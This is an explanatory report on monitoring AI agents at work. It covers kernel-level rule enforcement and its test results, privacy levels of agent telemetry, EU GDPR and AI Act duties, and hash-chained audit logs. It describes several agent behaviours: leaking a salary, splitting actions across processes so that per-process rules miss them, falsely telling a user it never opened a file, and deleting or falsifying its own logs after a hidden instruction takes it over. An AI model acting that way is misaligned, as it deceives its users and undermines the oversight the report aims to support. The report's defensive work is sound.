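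BPFence rules can also depend on what a process did earlier. In Galletta's example, an attacker reads a private key for SSH, a system for logging in to other computers, then connects to another machine and starts a program. Each step can be legitimate. The BPFence rule tracks whether a process has read the key and later made an SSH connection. If that process then tries to start a program, BPFence stops it. Simpler Linux filters don't track the earlier read, so they can only block every SSH connection or none.

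In this example, BPFence keeps a separate history for each process, and Galletta assumes that attackers don't split the steps among several processes to avoid a rule. Agents often split work this way without meaning to avoid a rule. In the customer summary, the script reads the spreadsheet and the agent posts the result, so the history of either process alone would be incomplete. Labels that spread between processes, as in ActPlane and ContractWarden, suit this case better.

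A rule that can refuse a connection may act too late if the agent connected before it read the sensitive file. ContractWarden therefore checks again each time a process sends data. In one of its tests, a process could send data over an open connection until it read a restricted file. Cui and colleagues found that ActPlane lacked this check.

A more basic objection is that software may decide too late when the model is remote. If a rule stops only the final post to the customer, the salaries may already have gone to the model's provider. Whether that matters depends on the company's agreement with the provider. A company that doesn't want the provider to have the salaries must stop the agent from reading them into its context, or run the model on the laptop.

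Checking each operation first also makes programs wait. With 100 rules loaded, ActPlane increased the median time to open a file from 0.58 to 13.4 microseconds. This makes little difference to an agent that spends seconds waiting for its model. Cui and colleagues measured much larger slowdowns with programs that repeatedly opened, read and closed files:

| Computer | ActPlane | ContractWarden |
|---|---|---|
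| Virtual machine | 33–61% | 12–13% |
| Physical computer | 137–179% | 36–62% |

These tests measure the slowdown for work that consists almost entirely of file operations, which few office tasks do. ContractWarden's developers also designed the tests. Zheng and colleagues measured a 1.9% slowdown for an agent's actions. Together, these results suggest that speed is a minor problem for most agents but could matter for programs that scan very large folders.

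### How often ActPlane was wrong

To test ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from the software projects and created five sequences of actions for each. Two sequences followed the rule and three broke it, directly, through a script or through a file that looked harmless. They then let an agent continue from each sequence and asked a language model to judge the outcome. A violation counted as corrected only if the system intervened and the agent then tried to comply. On sequences that followed the rule, even a warning counted as a false alarm.

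| System | Violations corrected (of 114) | False alarms (of 76) | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that checks tool calls | 44 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns that check tool calls | 38 | 28 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 | 75.8% |

ActPlane's advantage came mostly from detecting violations inside scripts and other files, where checks on tool calls found very few. Without the explanations, ActPlane detected about as many violations, but the agent usually didn't comply afterward.

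ActPlane still missed or failed to correct 28 violations and raised false alarms in 24% of the harmless sequences. The researchers had chosen many of those sequences to resemble violations, so the rate in ordinary work could be lower. Overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 false alarms. After an agent revised the rules behind the 28 failures, ActPlane corrected 26 of those violations. The researchers reran only those 28 sequences, so the result doesn't show whether the revised rules would cause more false alarms.

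An agent had also translated all 607 policies that ActPlane could enforce into ActPlane's rule language, for about 3 cents each. Less than 1% of the resulting checks concerned network operations, and most of the others concerned starting programs or changing files. The tests are therefore better evidence about how well ActPlane enforces programmers' instructions than about how well it stops data from leaving a laptop.

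A separate safety test covered 361 office and personal-assistant tasks. For each task, an agent read the description and wrote rules before the work began. Without ActPlane, 106 tasks ended in unsafe behaviour, and ActPlane prevented 78 of these, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. Many descriptions named the dangerous file or command, which made it easier to write a suitable rule. This would be harder for a request to summarise a customer's folder if the description didn't mention that the folder contained salaries.

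Some of the 28 remaining failures involved harmful text in a file or chat message, which ActPlane does not inspect. The same limitation would apply to the customer summary, because ActPlane's labels cannot show whether the summary contains a salary or only prices.

### When errors are too common for blocking

An organisation can accept some false alarms if a leak would do much more harm than an interruption. Let p be the probability that an action the software wants to block really is forbidden. If L is the cost of letting a forbidden action through and B is the cost of stopping a harmless one, blocking is worthwhile when

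p × L > (1 − p) × B.

If leaking the salaries would be 50 times as bad as delaying a harmless summary, blocking is worthwhile whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2%. By this calculation, the company should keep blocking even if most of the alarms are false.

The calculation depends on people tolerating the interruptions, and the October 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Jazz casts doubt on this. Mitchell (2026), in *Most DLP tools catch data loss only after exfiltration*, reports that 54% of respondents were handling DLP alerts that were mostly false. Colleagues had objected to enforcement in 71% of cases, and 54% of all respondents said they had softened it. Only 22% of organisations strictly blocked the routes by which data reaches generative AI tools, although respondents ranked these tools as the greatest risk.

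The Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026) reports that only 16% of respondents who had experienced a data loss said that DLP blocked their most significant incident before the data left. This is the survey's best-known figure, but it doesn't measure the share of attempted leaks that DLP stops, because a blocked leak does less damage and respondents are therefore less likely to consider it their most significant incident.

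Jazz, the Alliance's commercial partner, says its DLP software understands context and intent without rules, so Jazz benefits if companies conclude that older, rule-based products don't work. The survey also didn't compare rule-based products with context-based ones, so it can't show that the context-based ones make fewer errors.

A company can respond to a suspicious action without blocking it. In the translated ActPlane policies, 66% of the checks only notified the agent, 29% blocked an operation and 5% ended a process. For the customer summary, the software could hold the post and show the analyst that the agent had read the salary spreadsheet. A false alarm would take a minute or two to resolve, but the analyst would have to read the summary carefully to notice that the $62,000 average came from the salaries.

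## What the records reveal about employees and who can trust them

A company could record the analyst's prompts, the agent's commands and the text of the finished summary to find out whether a salary reached the customer. But the record would also contain the salary, so security staff who aren't allowed to open the salary spreadsheet could read it there. Commands can also contain passwords or access tokens.

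The record also describes a person's working day. Prompts may show that the analyst was behind on a report or used the agent to write to a doctor. Canale and Soulis warn that Agent Detector's hourly findings, which contain no text, still add up to a timeline of when each person works with an agent.

### Three levels of detail

Monitoring software can record an agent's work at roughly three levels of detail. Metadata, such as the time of a tool call and whether it succeeded, describes events without their content. Tool details add the inputs to each call, such as commands and file paths. Full text adds the user's prompts and the model's responses. The table applies these levels to the customer summary.

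| Level | What an investigator could establish | What the record exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | When the agent worked, which folder the analyst connected, and whether the analyst approved each step | Working hours and folder names |
| Tool details | Which command ran the script, and which files the agent opened with its own file tool | File names, search terms, and any passwords in commands |
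| Full text | What the analyst asked for, and whether the model's response stated a salary | The salary itself, and anything private in a prompt |

Even with the full text, the company would still need a file monitor to find out which files the script opened.

The levels also overlap. If the agent posts the summary through a tool, the summary may be one of the tool's inputs, so a company that records tool details but not responses could still store the whole summary.

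### Cowork's content-capture setting

A setting called `otlpContentCapture` controls how much text Cowork's event stream contains. An administrator deploys it to each computer with a list of the categories to include. Anthropic says that if nobody has set it, current versions of Claude Desktop send only metadata, while some older versions also send prompts, responses and tool details. A company with a mix of versions could collect the full text of some employees' work and only metadata about others, without having chosen either.

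An administrator can prevent this by setting the value to an empty list, `[]`. Leaving it blank doesn't work, because Claude Desktop treats a blank value as unset. An administrator who asks for prompts also gets responses by default, even if the list doesn't include them.

Whatever the setting, Anthropic's metadata identifies users by email address. It also includes the paths of connected folders and API error messages, which sometimes repeat part of the failed request. A folder name such as "Redundancies March" could suggest planned layoffs even if the record names no files in the folder. Anthropic suggests removing such details at the collector.

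Even with content capture turned off, a company that has switched on the Compliance API can still request transcripts that contain prompts and responses. Telling employees that the company collects "only metadata" would then be misleading.

Anthropic advises companies that capture tool details to plan how long they will keep them and who may read them. Lineage makes it difficult to decide how long to keep them, because tracing a file's origin may require records from a year ago. As a compromise, a company could delete prompts and responses after a few weeks but keep the links between files for longer. An investigator could still trace the summary to the salary spreadsheet, but would have to read the summary itself to find out whether it contained a salary.

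### Agent Detector's notice

Canale and Soulis designed Agent Detector to collect less than any of the three levels. It records which AI tools are present or running, but not what people do with them. If a setting sends an agent's requests to a particular web address, Agent Detector keeps only the server name from that address.

Agent Detector shows users a notice that they must acknowledge, and records which version of the company's policy they saw. The notice returns at every scan while the agent remains, so acknowledging it doesn't give them permission to keep the agent.

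Canale and Soulis give three reasons for showing people a notice instead of blocking their agents. Blocking may push people towards personal devices, where the company sees nothing. Most users act in good faith and may not know that a policy exists. Companies already have other software that can block programs and websites. These reasons are plausible, but the researchers haven't tested the notice on a workforce. They acknowledge that hourly reminders could annoy people, especially since the evaluated version also shows the notice for approved tools.

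Canale and Soulis also recommend starting with a silent phase to measure false alarms before the notice interrupts anyone. During that phase, employees would depend entirely on what the company had told them beforehand. Canale and Soulis would inform and consult staff before their proposed field study.

### What European law requires of workplace monitoring

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to these records because they describe identifiable people. Canale and Soulis explain that an employer needs a legal basis to collect them, and that for security monitoring this is typically its legitimate interest in protecting its systems. Public authorities need a different basis for their official tasks. Consent is a poor alternative because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. A click on Agent Detector's notice therefore shows that someone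 received information, not that they agreed to monitoring.

The GDPR also limits the data to what is "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. Employers must inform employees when they collect it. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, the employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment, which examines whether the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. Canale and Soulis think employers should assume that an hourly scan of every laptop needs this assessment.

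A French case shows the limits of legitimate interest. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, lists a €40,000 penalty in February 2025 for a real estate company whose software recorded "periods of inactivity" and regularly took screenshots of home workers' computers. Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work*, a law firm's account, reports that the French data-protection authority (CNIL) found the software interfered disproportionately with employees' rights, so the company could not rely on legitimate interest. Lewis Silkin's *Property watch* (2025) adds that the company had not carried out the required impact assessment and that the CNIL considered its small size when setting the fine.

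Canale and Soulis note that French labour law also requires employers to tell employees about a monitoring device before it collects information about them. In companies with at least 50 employees, the employer must also inform and consult the works council, the employees' elected body, before introducing such monitoring. According to Service-Public.fr, the French government's information site, permanent supervision, such as keystroke recording or constant screen sharing, is lawful only in exceptional cases justified by the nature of the task.

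A record of an agent's work usually covers less than a keystroke recorder, which captures everything a person types. Hunton's *French Data Protection Authority Rules on Keylogger Software* notes that this could include private emails, bank card numbers and passwords. The difference shrinks as more of a person's work goes through the agent. Full transcripts cover a small part of the job for an analyst who uses an agent twice a week, but for a programmer who instructs one all day, they could come close to permanent supervision, which the employer would find harder to defend as proportionate.

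### Employers' duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for the AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the text of the rules for deployers, meaning organisations that use such systems. Three of them concern records and employees:

- **Logs:** the deployer must keep the logs that the system generates automatically, if it controls them, for at least six months. Other laws, particularly data-protection law, may set a different period.
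- **Notice:** an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before it uses the system at work.
- **Impact assessment:** where the GDPR requires an assessment, the deployer must use the information that the system's provider supplies.

Employers don't have to follow these rules yet. Most high-risk uses were originally due to be covered from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws regulate. Systems in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

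One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then.

### When an office agent falls outside those duties

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain that classification depends mainly on the purpose the provider intends for a system. An agent that summarises a customer's folder is therefore not high-risk merely because people use it at work. For employment, the high-risk purposes are recruitment, decisions about the terms of someone's work, promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to personal behaviour or traits, and monitoring or evaluating workers. If an agent has none of these purposes and no other purpose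 listed in Annex III, the duties in Article 26 don't apply to it, but the GDPR still applies to any personal data in its logs.

The European Commission's *Employment* classifies software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but not software that suggests flights and hotels for business trips. A writing assistant that improves a manager's promotion report is exempt if the manager has already finished the evaluation and the assistant doesn't change the outcome.

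General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their makers often advertise them for almost any office task. Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat such a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. An employer can also change an ordinary agent's status by turning it into a tool for scoring employees, and could then take on the provider's obligations as well as the deployer's.

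The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### When the monitoring software is high-risk

The software that monitors an agent may fall into the high-risk category even if the agent doesn't. A plain log or a fixed rule that blocks one address probably doesn't count as AI under the Act. But some products use a model to judge what people and their agents are doing, and the European Commission treats AI intended to systematically monitor workers' behaviour as high-risk, even if it doesn't affect pay or hours.

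The draft makes two relevant exceptions. The first covers AI that an employer uses "purely and exclusively" for safety or to protect property and company assets. The second covers AI that helps workers with their tasks and reports possible problems only to them. The Commission's example of the second is software that flags information before it goes to the wrong recipient. Software that held the customer summary and warned only the analyst would fit this exception well.

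If the software also alerted the security team, the company would have to rely on the exception for protecting assets. It could lose that exception if managers used the alerts in performance reviews. Products that give each employee a risk score are a difficult case because a company may buy them to protect its data, but the Commission lists "employee risk profiling" as an example of monitoring behaviour. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026) notes that systems that profile people also can't use the Act's general exemption for low-risk tasks.

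### The agent's account and records outside its reach

Suppose the customer reports seeing a salary, and the agent tells the analyst that it never opened the spreadsheet. That answer is only a claim. A session file on the laptop is better evidence, but an agent that runs with the analyst's rights may be able to edit or delete the file. A hidden instruction that has taken over the agent could also make it remove the traces.

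Evidence is stronger if the agent can't change it afterwards. Cowork sends its events to a collector, and an agent without access to it can't alter them there. But a program that interfered with the exporter on the user's computer could stop or falsify events before they were sent.

A kernel-level monitor doesn't rely on the agent's own report of what it did, and an agent with ordinary user rights usually can't turn the monitor off. Administrator rights remove much of this protection. Canale and Soulis say a user with these rights could disable Agent Detector's scheduled scans, and they recommend an alert if a computer sends no scan summary for more than a day. They also caution that the program's record of who acknowledged a notice doesn't prove that the person did so.

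Neither the analyst nor a local agent can alter the provider's transcript, but it comes from the company that sells the agent. The most convincing evidence would therefore be records that agree and are controlled by different people, such as a file monitor's record of the script opening the spreadsheet and a transcript in which the script returns the salaries.

### How chained hashes reveal edits

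Someone who controls the collector could still change the records later, but chained hashes make such changes detectable. A hash function turns text of any length into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, and changing a single character produces a different one. With a secure function, nobody has a practical way to find another text with the same code.

In a chained log, the software calculates each code from the new entry and the previous code:

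hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ).

Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its code, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of text. In the table, someone changes the second entry to hide that the script opened the salary spreadsheet. The codes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original code | Code after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The script starts | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. The script opens the spreadsheet (changed to "the price list") | 03ba | e95d |
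| 3. The agent saves the summary | b862 | 41f7 |
| 4. The agent posts the summary | 5d09 | c2a3 |

Every code from the second entry onward is different. If the editor left the old codes in place, anyone who recalculated the chain would find the mismatch. A careful editor would replace them all, so the company also needs to keep a copy of the latest code somewhere the editor can't reach. If that copy is 5d09 but the log now ends in c2a3, someone has changed the log.

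If the employer controls both the log and the saved code, it can rewrite them together, so the chain gives an employee in a dispute with the employer little reason to believe the record. An outside auditor or the works council could keep the code instead, without access to any of the entries.

### What a chain cannot show

A chain protects only what the software wrote down. If the script ran in a virtual machine and no monitor recorded it opening the spreadsheet, the chain would still be valid without that event. It would also be valid if the agent had reported something false. If someone removed the most recent entries before anyone had saved a later code, the shorter chain would pass the check too.

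A chain can also reveal that someone destroyed records, but it can't restore them. For that, the company needs a second copy.

Chaining appears to conflict with deleting personal data, because removing an entry breaks the calculation. The software can avoid this by first hashing each entry separately and then building the chain from those hashes:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(eᵢ)).

The company can then delete the text of an old prompt and keep its hash, and the rest of the chain still works. The hash can leak information if the deleted text was easy to guess. Someone who knew that an entry consisted of a name and a salary could hash every whole-dollar salary up to $200,000 and look for a match, which takes a laptop a second or so. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry and deleting the number along with the text.

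### Microsoft's tamper-evident log

Microsoft has adopted a related principle for agents on Windows. Agents must be able to produce logs of their activities, and Windows should be able to verify those activities with "a tamper-evident audit log", meaning one in which later changes are detectable. Chained hashes are a common way to build such a log, but Microsoft doesn't say which method it would use.

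The Microsoft page that states this principle, last updated on 5 December 2025, doesn't describe a working tamper-evident log, so the log was still a goal at that point. It is unclear whether Microsoft has built one since.

Under another of Microsoft's principles, administrators and the system itself should have no special access to an agent, which should answer only to the person it acts for. This limit affects how far an employee could trust such a log. Without it, an administrator could direct the analyst's agent to open the salary spreadsheet, and the log would accurately record that the agent had opened it, though the analyst had never asked it to.
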